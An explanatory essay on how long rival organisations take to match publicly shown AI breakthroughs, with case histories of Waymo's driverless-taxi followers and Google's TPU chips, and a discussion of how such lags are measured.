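# AI breakthroughs that rivals took years to match after seeing them in public

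## What counts as matching a public breakthrough

The first organisation to show a new artificial intelligence (AI) capability in public is the leader, and an organisation that then tries to reach the same capability is a follower. How long followers take matters to investors, to governments that want to slow the spread of a technology, and to anyone asking how much time a leader has to be careful. That time has ranged from months to years. After OpenAI announced o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, several rivals had reasoning models of their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, went years without an American equal at its scale. In October 2026 it still drove about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's Robotaxi service, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*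 (Lambert, 2026).

Some of that difference surely comes from the technologies, but some also comes from how catching up is measured. A laboratory counted as having followed o1 once it had released a model of the same kind, whereas a rival of Waymo gets little credit for one driverless car because observers want to see a fleet.

### What outsiders learn from a demonstration

A public demonstration is an event that shows outsiders that a capability exists, whether or not the leader discloses the method. Demonstrations differ in how much else they reveal. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions. To study how rivals follow a leader, it helps to separate four layers of openness.

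The most basic layer of disclosure is that the thing is possible. The second is how well it works. A journalist's ride in a driverless car shows that the technology is possible, while a table of scores on a public test also gives rivals a target. The third is the method, meaning the system's design and the procedure and settings used to train it. The last is working parts, such as the code, the data or the trained model itself. A trained neural network consists of weights, the numerical parameters that define how the model behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), so anyone who can download the weights of an open-weight model already has the capability and doesn't need to match it.

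Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), a set of case studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates the effects of the last two layers. Cottier estimated that publishing all the training settings saves a follower about 8% of the computing cost of a copy, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. He also estimated that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. These are rough guesses, but it is plausible that a missing layer hurts a small group more than a rich laboratory that can write the code itself.

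Full disclosure would not eliminate the delay either. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have what Bostrom calls a period of effective monopoly even when anyone is free to use the idea. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that understood a rival's language model method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months.

### The "four-minute mile" effect

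Some writers have argued that the most useful thing to learn about a breakthrough is that it is possible. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the atomic bomb to make this case in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He compared research to codebreaking, where the most valuable thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". On this view, the United States gave away its one important secret by showing that a bomb could work.

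Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes spreading data (a blueprint) from spreading an idea (that fission could drive a bomb), and both from drawing attention to one promising possibility among many already in print. A demonstration without technical detail can still spread the idea and draw attention to it.

The popular name for this comes from Roger Bannister, who in May 1954 became the first man to run a mile in under four minutes. As Epoch AI describes the AI version, one laboratory's breakthrough makes others realise they can do it too, and they work hard to reproduce it.

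The four-minute mile is poor evidence for the effect. Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) counts only one runner, John Landy, who broke the barrier after Bannister in 1954, three more in 1955, and ten in all within two and a half years. Inspirational websites claim two dozen within a year. The article also compares the mile with the 1,500 metres, a slightly shorter race with no famous round-number barrier. If disbelief had held milers back, 1,500-metre times should have been better than the equivalent mile times. Instead, the two records moved together, and nobody ran the 1,500-metre equivalent of a four-minute mile until after Bannister's race. In the 5,000 metres, Gunder Hägg broke the equally round barrier of 14 minutes, and his record then stood for twelve years. The site's explanation is that the Second World War stopped athletics in most countries, so a decade of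 progress arrived at once.

Elite runners and track experts generally thought a four-minute mile was possible and expected Landy, Bannister or the American Wes Santee to run one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A mile and a milestone* (2004). A commenter on the forum post *The 4 minute mile effect* objects more generally that where performance improves steadily, many people will cross any threshold soon after the first person does, even if the first person did not inspire them.

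That objection applies to AI as well. When rivals catch up within months, the demonstration may have set them to work, or they may have been nearly there already. GPT-3 offers some evidence on this. A Rethink Priorities study by Cottier found that Google's laboratories and DeepMind had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model before OpenAI published in May 2020, but hadn't realized how useful it would be. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the accelerating factors. But he also guesses that, without OpenAI's papers, somebody else would have reached the same model or the underlying insight in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If that is right, the demonstration sped rivals up by months, and probably not by years.

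Wiener's argument also depended on able scientists and existing laboratories being widely spread, which is why he expected other countries to build the bomb within a few years. *Model capabilities and four minute mile*, a short post on why the best AI models cluster together, lists similar conditions: intense competition, a shared pool of ideas, and roughly equal access to money and computing hardware. It adds that following quickly is harder in many other technology industries. Proof that something is possible removes doubt but doesn't supply a chip factory or a fleet of cars, so its effect should be strongest where doubt was the main obstacle.

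### Two clocks

Follower lag is the time from a stated starting event at the leader to a stated matching event at a follower. The starting event can be the leader's first private use of a system, its first public demonstration, the publication of the method or the launch of a product, which don't always happen in that order. The matching event can be a follower demonstrating something of the same kind, equaling the leader's results on a test, or running an equal service at scale.

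Business scholars have long faced the same problem. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, complain that writers on the advantages of being first seldom settle whether the firm was first in the technology, the product or the development of the market. The standard in their field is to count from when a firm enters a new market with a commercial product. They also cite a study of 46 major product innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–86. That measure counts a competitor as soon as it enters, even if it has only a hundredth of the pioneer's customers.

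An invented case shows how far the choice can stretch a single history. A company called Alder builds a robot that sorts household recycling. Alder starts using it in its own plant in January 2018, shows it to the press in November 2018, sells sorting as a service from May 2019 and publishes its method in July 2019. A rival, Birch, demonstrates a similar robot in January 2020. Birch equals Alder's original accuracy on a standard test in July 2020, and by March 2022 it sorts as many tonnes a week as Alder did in its first year of business. Everyone agrees on the dates, but the lag in months depends on which start one pairs with which end:

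| Clock starts at Alder's | Birch's demonstration (Jan 2020) | Equal test results (Jul 2020) | Equal service (Mar 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First private use (Jan 2018) | 24 | 30 | 50 |
| First showing (Nov 2018) | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| Commercial launch (May 2019) | 8 | 14 | 34 |
| Published method (Jul 2019) | 6 | 12 | 32 |

Someone can report 6 months to show that imitation is quick, or 50 months to show that it is slow. The 20 months from first showing to equal test results is no more correct than either figure, but it is closer to what most people mean by catching up with something they have seen.

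In real cases, the lag also depends on which dates are used. DeepMind's Gopher, a better language model than GPT-3, is dated December 2020, and Rethink Priorities uses that date to give a lag of 7 months. But DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders waited 19 months for evidence that anyone had caught up. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have had its GPT-3 paper ready about four months earlier than it did, which would make the lag to Gopher's December 2020 date 11 months. For reasoning models, Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced one about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier.

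A measure of how fast rivals catch up after seeing a breakthrough in public should start at the first public demonstration, because before then outsiders could react only to leaks and rumours. The leader's true head start is longer by however many months it kept the system to itself, and this longer interval is the relevant one for safety. Bostrom imagines a developer whose finished system needs another six months of work before its makers can control it. If a rival is close behind, the developer may be unable to do that work without losing the lead.

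People argue more about when a rival has matched a breakthrough than about when to start counting, especially for services. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was offering free rides in the city in September 2026. That is a demonstration, but hardly equal to a large paid service yet. A month later, Elon Musk declared victory over Waymo because Tesla's cars had driven more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. In the same week's news, Lambert put the national ratio at seven to one in Waymo's favour.

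### Matching, copying and moving targets

Matching means reaching the leader's earlier level on a stated measure, by any method. Replication is narrower, because the follower must rebuild the same system by the same method and get nearly the same results. For language models, Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, requires an identical architecture, training from scratch, and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, only just qualified, with accuracy about 2% lower on average over 14 tests. By his count, it arrived 23 months after GPT-3, while DeepMind's Gopher, which was not built as a copy, took 7 months. A laboratory that can copy a system usually has more to gain from surpassing it, so the date of the first replication can badly overstate how long rivals went without the capability.

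The lag also depends on which rival is measured. The first follower's lag is how long the leader had the field to itself. Because it is the shortest of all the rivals' lags, it tends to fall when more rivals join, even if none of them works any faster. A particular rival, such as one company or one country's industry, may take far longer. Which company counts as the leader can also depend on how the field is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery count Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, while an earlier study classed it as a follower in copiers generally.

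A rival can match the leader's earlier level without ever catching up, because the leader may keep improving. If Alder had tripled its tonnage by March 2022, Birch would have matched Alder's old level but still been well short of its new one. If both improved at the same rate, Birch would reach every level Alder had reached, but always with the same delay. Waymo's September 2026 total of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California was its highest yet, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), so a rival could reach Waymo's volume of a few years earlier without coming near its current one.

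### Unmatched cases

If no follower has caught up yet, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum for the lag. If a company showed a system in January 2020 and nobody had matched it by December 2026, the lag is more than 83 months, and it might turn out to be 84 or 300. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these cases out of an average, or counting the 83 months as the final lag, makes followers look faster than they are.

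The minimum is also easy to misread as a measure of difficulty. When no match is public, followers may have tried and failed, succeeded in private (as DeepMind did for a year with Gopher), or never tried. Rethink Priorities found only two open attempts to copy GPT-3, Meta's and an unsuccessful one by EleutherAI. In early 2022 a list of replications would have shown GPT-3 as unmatched, more than a year after DeepMind had built something better. Sometimes rivals lose interest because a different product has made the old one pointless, which Lieberman and Montgomery call substitution, as distinct from imitation. Their example is the Digital Equipment Corporation, a successful pioneer of minicomputers until personal computers displaced them. The absence of a match is good evidence of difficulty only when capable organisations spent serious money on trying.

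### Kinds of evidence

Case histories, such as those of driverless taxis and Google's AI chips, are the best place to look for that spending. They can show who tried, what each rival had to build and where it got stuck, but not how common slow imitation is, since people write up these cases because they were slow. Deliberate rebuilds of DeepMind's systems are closer to experiments because the rebuilders state their target and start from known information, so the shortfall gives some idea of what the original publication left out. Researchers can compare many language models on common tests to estimate a typical lag and track how it changes, though equal scores need not mean equal usefulness. Industry surveys and histories of weapons supply far more cases than AI can, including technologies whose followers needed factories and trained workers, but they cover other periods and often measure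 the delay differently.

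## Case history: driverless taxis after Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. Uber, General Motors, Ford, Apple, Amazon, Tesla and Baidu have all tried to build something similar, and most spent years on it. Because so many companies tried, driverless taxis are a better test of how hard a breakthrough is to match than GPT-3, which only two groups openly tried to copy.

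### Four milestones

Google gave rides for years before any was truly driverless. Steve Mahan, a Californian who is legally blind, sat in the driver's seat of a Google Prius in 2012, but a test driver and a police escort went with him. In 2014 he rode in a closed parking lot, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). On 20 October 2015 he rode alone through the suburbs of Austin, Texas, in what Waymo (2016) calls the world's first fully self-driven car ride. The car had no steering wheel or pedals, so he couldn't have taken over. Alphabet told the public about the ride nearly fourteen months later, on 13 December 2016, the day it launched Waymo as a company (KERA News, 2016).

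Waymo's minivans began driving regularly in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel in mid-October 2017, according to *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*, a page from Colorado's transport department (CDOT). Waymo (2017) announced this in November. Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the number of minivans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, at about 100. Waymo (2020) opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020. By mid-April 2026, the company was selling 500,000 rides a week in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three*.

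Most of the followers' dates come from their own announcements. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, first carried staff with nobody in the front seats in November 2021 and opened to the public three months later. Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced in August 2022 that it had permits to charge for rides in Wuhan and Chongqing with no staff in the car. Zoox carried employees on public roads in its own shuttle in February 2023. The shuttle was taking staff to work by May 2024, according to *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024), and it opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. Its count of miles without monitors starts on 22 January 2026, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology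 site IT之家.

The figures in brackets are the months since Waymo publicly reached the same milestone.

| Milestone | Waymo | Cruise | Baidu | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public-road ride with nobody able to take over | Oct 2015, public in Dec 2016 | Nov 2021 (59) | by Aug 2022 (68 or less) | Feb 2023 (74) | Jan 2026 (109) |
| Regular driverless operation | Nov 2017 | by Feb 2022 (51 or less) | by Aug 2022 (57 or less) | by May 2024 (78 or less) | Jan 2026 (98) |
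| Service open to the public | Oct 2020 | Feb 2022 (16) | Aug 2022 (22) | Sep 2025 (59) | Jan 2026 (63) |
| 500,000 paid rides a week | by Apr 2026 | closed in 2024 | no report yet (over 7) | no report yet (over 7) | no report yet (over 7) |

Every follower was closer behind Waymo in opening a public service than in giving a first driverless ride. Cruise was nearly five years behind the news of Mahan's ride but only 16 months behind Waymo's public launch, and Tesla was 109 months behind on the first and 63 on the second. The lags shrank mostly because Waymo took five years to get from Mahan's ride to a public service, while Tesla passed the first three milestones on one day. In any case, none of the rivals was trying to sell a single ride like Mahan's, in a pod with a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

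### Ranking rivals by the risks they take

Companies seldom publish the figures that would show how good their systems are, so in *Robotaxi Timeline* Brad Templeton judges them by the risks they take in public. He reasons that a team sends out a car with no safety driver only after concluding from its private data that this is safe enough. Carrying passengers is a stronger sign, especially when anyone can film the ride and publish the video. He lists Waymo's milestones in order and estimates how far each rival has progressed. Templeton once worked on Google's car project, but anyone can check most of the milestones.

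The method assumes that companies are about equally cautious. Cruise was in the middle of a big expansion in 2023, which put it high on the timeline. That October one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian, and regulators made the company stop. Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner told Meyer that some companies may be tempted to move too fast in order to justify themselves to their investors, whereas Google's profits let Waymo grow cautiously. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a bold launch comes from a good system or from impatient owners.

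Templeton put Tesla eight years behind Waymo. At the time Tesla had only Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to watch constantly. By his account it could complete a few trips in a row, about as well as Waymo's cars in 2014 or 2015, but couldn't go 1,000 miles without several safety incidents. He said Tesla wouldn't necessarily need eight years to catch up, because it could use AI techniques that hadn't existed when Waymo was building its system.

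Both the estimate and the caveat seem to have held up so far. Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its Austin cars in January 2026, eight years and two months after Waymo announced regular driverless operation. But that was within about two years of Templeton's assessment, while Waymo had needed five or six years to get from the same level to a public service.

Tesla's fleet at first looked even further behind. In June 2026 it had about 20 active driverless cars in Austin, 3 in Dallas and 6 in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro*. If Korosec's count is right, Waymo had more than that in one suburb in November 2017, so Tesla was over eight and a half years behind by this measure. Musk said the company was waiting for a software rewrite before adding many cars.

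Tesla's fleet then grew quickly. After a batch of registrations on 17 November 2026, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, IT之家 reported. About half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, its new two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, however. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered there by late November. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) used a crowd-sourced tracker to put the whole fleet at more than 1,300 on 2 December.

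Waymo's fleet had passed 1,500 vehicles by May 2025, according to *China And The U.S. Are Racing To Deploy Robotaxis* (Nedelea, 2025). Measured by fleet size, Tesla's lag therefore fell from more than eight years to less than two in about six months. The true improvement is probably smaller, because Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in October. In early December, passengers could also ride in a Cybercab only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. Still, the lag can shrink so quickly that its size at any one time is a poor predictor of how long a follower will need to catch up.

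Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million. But Tesla didn't say whether its total included miles with a human supervisor, and Waymo's early miles were research driving with much older technology.

### The Chinese followers

AutoX, a Chinese company backed by Alibaba, launched China's first robotaxi service without a safety driver on board in 2021, according to Nedelea. That was between 3 and 14 months after Waymo opened to the public. Concrete information about AutoX is sparse, and the company may have matched Waymo in little more than operating without a safety driver. Baidu is a stronger case. It lagged Waymo by 22 months, compared with 59 for Zoox and 63 for Tesla, the surviving American followers. Cruise, also American, was quicker than Baidu but no longer exists.

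Baidu also trailed Waymo in scale. Its Apollo Go service reported 2.2 million driverless rides in the second quarter of 2025, or about 170,000 a week, when Waymo was giving around 250,000 a week, up from 50,000 a year earlier. WeRide had a driverless service in Guangzhou by late 2025, and Pony.ai had them in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Robotaxis Race Waymo to Take Driverless Cars Global*. Americans who describe Waymo as years ahead of everyone are usually considering only the United States.

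A June 2026 index from the research and advisory firm Autnmy AI, reported in Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, supports this. It placed Waymo first, then Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, with Tesla fifth. The index scores companies from 0 to 100 on autonomous operations, scale, revenue, commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency, and the first three make up 70% of the total. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't recompute the scores or see how much the order depends on the weights. Paid driverless service also raises a company's score, so the index measures business more than driving ability. Tesla's fleet was tiny in June, and an index from December might well place it higher.

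The Chinese companies had help that American ones lacked. Beijing treats autonomous driving as a strategic sector and wants China to lead the world in it by 2035, although regulators stopped approving new vehicles and cities for several months in late 2024 after an outcry over taxi drivers' jobs. China's electric-car industry supplies cheap parts. Baidu's RT6 taxi carries almost 40 sensors, including eight lidar units, which measure distance with laser light, yet costs about $28,800. James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, also credits the country's science graduates.

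Baidu was still growing in autumn 2026. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on its third-quarter results, gives 34 million kilometres of autonomous driving in the quarter and a presence in 30 cities. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter. Baidu's total mileage comes to about 2.6 million kilometres a week, so 500,000 weekly rides could average only about 5 kilometres each, even with no driving between passengers. Baidu therefore probably hasn't reached Waymo's fourth milestone.

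The safety of these services is harder to judge. Templeton ranked Baidu ahead because of its fleet and its 70,000 or more rides a week, but he had no accurate information on its safety. Weisong Shi of the University of Delaware thinks it is very difficult to say which country's technology is ahead. There is good evidence that Chinese companies quickly followed Waymo in offering services, but much weaker evidence that they quickly matched its safety.

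### Why a good drive is far from a safe service

Suppose a car makes a given kind of serious error at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%. That gives rn = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, 100 miles without a serious error is enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about one every 33 miles. Human drivers in one comparison crashed 4.06 times per million miles, or about once every 246,000 miles. A company starting with no data would need to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that it was no worse.

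Deaths are so rare that their rate takes far longer to measure. Roughly 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If there are no deaths in n miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/n, which falls to the American rate at about 270 million miles. A single death raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the distance required to about 430 million miles. Tesla's driverless total rose from 380,000 miles on 22 July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to a million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). At that pace, about 100,000 miles a week, driving 270 million miles would take more than fifty years.

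Waymo had just driven that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that its cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. This doesn't prove that Waymo matches human drivers on deaths, because the calculation requires a record without any, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo and other stopped cars. Blaming the Waymo for that would be unfair, but the human rate also includes deaths that careful drivers couldn't prevent. The average for all American roads is also a crude benchmark for taxis that work mainly in cities.

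Injuries are common enough to give a clearer answer. Over those 270 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer with injured pedestrians. These are the company's own analyses, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The overall figure depends a good deal on where the cars drive, since the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

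Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised another difficulty with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Companies following Waymo have the same problem and less data. If Tesla rewrites its software, its earlier miles become weaker evidence about the new version.

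Tesla's early claims show how little a small clean record can prove. In July it cited 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents". Even if that meant no crashes of any kind, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 7.9 per million miles, about twice the human rate in the insurance institute's study. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short machine-written summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, says that by 18 October Tesla's robotaxis had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) without injuring anyone, while human drivers would have been expected to have nine injury crashes. The total includes California, where Tesla had been using human supervisors, which makes the result less impressive. Drawing on federal crash reports, a critic who writes as Motorhead argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that robotaxi crashes have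 been rising faster than miles driven. Tesla's service may be safe, but there is much less public evidence for its safety than for Waymo's.

A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept running on city streets. The company says no one was hurt and no cars collided. But it had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then made corrections and began restoring the rides in late July. Cars that share software can make the same mistake, which may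 be why three entered the same closure.

On 21 November InsideEVs reported that Waymo was also recalling its robotaxis because they dealt poorly with human instructions. Eleven years after its first driverless ride, Waymo was still finding ordinary road situations that its cars couldn't handle.

### What a follower has to build

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. Rivals can see these sensors on the roof and buy similar ones, and most have. Maps are also less of a barrier than they seem. Templeton points out that robotaxis have to be able to drive without an accurate map, because construction can change a road overnight. Operators still keep their robotaxis within defined service areas. Templeton correctly predicted that Tesla would do the same, although it relies less on maps.

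Nearly 3.2 million Teslas drive around the United States every day, and 1.1 million owners subscribe to FSD, according to the Axios article on mobility. No robotaxi company has nearly as many cars. If the quantity of driving data had been decisive, Tesla should have been first. Waymo argues that supervised driving is the wrong kind of data. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) describes a list of ten lessons in which Waymo says that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace what a system learns with no human backup. One reason is that when a human driver takes over, no one sees what the car would have done next.

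Waymo has an obvious interest in saying this, but it did try driver assistance. Meyer reports that Google first designed its technology as a copilot that would hand control back to a human when necessary, then concluded that this was unsafe. Tesla has since shown that a company can get from driver assistance to a driverless service, but it took a long time, and the service is too new for anyone to judge how safe it is.

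Driverless taxis still depend on people. Waymo's remote staff help when a vehicle has a problem it can't resolve, which is why Reimer prefers to call the cars highly automated. Motorhead counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal reports on Tesla crashes. The number of cars one remote worker can look after affects a fleet's cost and how quickly it can grow. Companies don't usually publish that number, so a demonstration with ten cars can look the same whether one person or ten are watching them.

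A robotaxi company also has to charge, clean and repair its cars and send them to where passengers are waiting. Waymo mostly leaves cleaning and maintenance to partners, and it buys its cars from other manufacturers. Uber is spending $100 million on charging hubs for robotaxis in three cities. Tesla already has car factories and a large charging network, which helps to explain how it could add so many vehicles in a few weeks once it decided to. Templeton nonetheless thinks that after its first empty car, Waymo spent most of its time on rare road events, which a company has to discover, handle and test one after another.

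Regulatory approval has delayed some followers more than others. Zoox's shuttle has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so the company fell under different federal safety standards from companies that adapt ordinary cars (Inland News Today, *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). The federal road-safety agency let Zoox demonstrate the shuttle on public roads in August 2025 but didn't clear it to charge fares until the end of July 2026. That exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. By the time it was granted, more than half a million people had ridden in Zoox vehicles (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

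Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August, but it still needed state and local approval elsewhere, and its San Francisco rides were free in September. It entered the last quarter of 2026 with federal permission to grow and funding from Amazon, but it was still a small service. By the end of July, it had carried about as many people in total as Waymo gave rides in a week.

### The companies that gave up

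One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber didn't abandon the project until 2020. The death did great damage, but Uber also had an easier option than most of Waymo's rivals. It could stop trying to match Waymo and still offer robotaxis to its customers by letting other companies develop the cars. It now has partnerships with many of them.

Argo AI, the start-up that Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022 without any comparable accident. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver assistance because it had decided that profitable driverless cars at scale were too far away. Apple closed its car project in February 2024 after years of expensive work, according to Meyer, and had never tested a car on public roads without a human safety driver. Few companies have more money than Apple, so lack of funds can't explain that failure.

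Cruise came closest to matching Waymo. In 2023 California's regulators let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A few months later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit and dragged her. The state suspended Cruise's driverless operations, and the company soon halted them nationwide. It began testing again in Arizona with safety drivers, but General Motors closed the business in late 2024. Dubai, which had given Cruise exclusive rights to run robotaxis, then made deals in quick succession with three other Waymo rivals, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai.

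These exits were partly due to luck. Waymo had accidents too. Two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix, which led to a recall, and in 2024 federal regulators were investigating 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions with stationary objects such as gates and parked cars. None was as serious as the accidents at Uber and Cruise. Meyer leaves open whether Waymo had better safeguards or was simply lucky, which is hard to tell from so few serious accidents. If Cruise had avoided hitting that one pedestrian, Waymo's lead over its nearest American rival might now look like a year or two.

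An accident closes a driverless taxi company only if its owner then stops funding it. Alphabet funded Waymo for eleven years before Waymo had a public service, and investors have added large sums since, including $16 billion in 2026, much of it from Alphabet. General Motors and Ford funded rivals out of their carmaking businesses and expected results sooner.

### Regulation, cameras and demand

Strict rules can lengthen the lag, especially for an unusual vehicle, but they don't explain why so many companies had nothing ready to put on the road. Regulation clearly delayed Zoox and ended Cruise's driverless service, and Axios blamed regulatory restrictions for limiting Musk's plans. But Texas places fewer restrictions on driverless cars than most states, and Tesla had only 29 active ones there in June 2026. Musk said the company was waiting for software. Apple and Argo left before permission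 to run a large service was their main problem, and Waymo had to satisfy the same California regulators as Cruise.

Tesla's choice to use only cameras is a more specific explanation. Waymo says cameras alone can't deliver safe autonomy at full scale, and Templeton thought the lack of lidar and radar might block Tesla. It may have delayed Tesla by some years. Yet Zoox, which has sensors at every corner of its vehicle, opened to the public only four months before Tesla removed its monitors. Baidu used lidar and was much quicker than both. If relying on cameras were the main reason American followers were slow, the companies with lidar should have done better than they did. Tesla's growth in late 2026 is also strong evidence that cameras can support a driverless service, though they may still prove less safe.

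Weak demand is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by April 2026. Templeton adds that driverless taxis would have been very popular during the pandemic if Waymo had been ready to expand. But nobody had seen those ride numbers when Ford gave up in 2022, and a popular service can still lose money. Doubts about profit were more reasonable. A company that doubted it would ever earn back its investment had good reason to stop, even if it believed it could match Waymo.

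## Case history: Google's own AI chips

In May 2016 Google announced that it had designed its own processor for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had been using it for more than a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta took between three and eight years to put comparable chips of their own into service. Unlike Waymo's rivals, they could buy a good substitute in the meantime. Nvidia sold graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit neural networks well because they do many calculations at once. Google's rivals may therefore have taken so long because they didn't need their own chips, even if they could have made them sooner.

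### What the first TPU did

A neural network mostly multiplies each layer's inputs by weights and sums the products. Developers first train the network to find good weights, then run it on new inputs, which is called inference. The first TPU did only inference.

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google had discussed special hardware since 2006. At first, the few jobs that would have benefited could run almost free on spare computers. In 2013, Google projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, and bought ordinary GPUs for training.

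The main part of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds one weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a running total. The inputs move through the grid from left to right while the totals move down. Suppose one column holds the weights 3 and 5, and the inputs are 2 and 4. The top cell multiplies 2 by 3 and passes 6 down. The next cell multiplies 4 by 5, adds the 6 and passes on 26, which is the sum the network needs. Engineers call this a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by the heart.

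The grid reduces memory reads, which use much more power than arithmetic, because the chip reads each input once and uses it in all 256 columns. The TPU also works with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation).

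The grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells. Each does two operations per tick of the clock, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Most of Google's networks fell far short of this peak. The chip could fetch only 34 billion bytes of weights a second from its main memory. To reach the peak, it had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps with each byte (46 trillion steps a second divided by 34 billion bytes). One network, of a type that made up 61% of the TPU's work, did only 200, which limited it to about 15% of the peak, or 14 trillion operations a second. Its measured speed was 12.3 trillion. Memory speed limited four of the six networks the team tested. A network that reused its weights much more reached 86 trillion.

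Even so, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU and 29 times as fast as an Intel Haswell processor, averaged over Google's actual mix of work. It did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU, or 14 to 16 times when including the host server's power.

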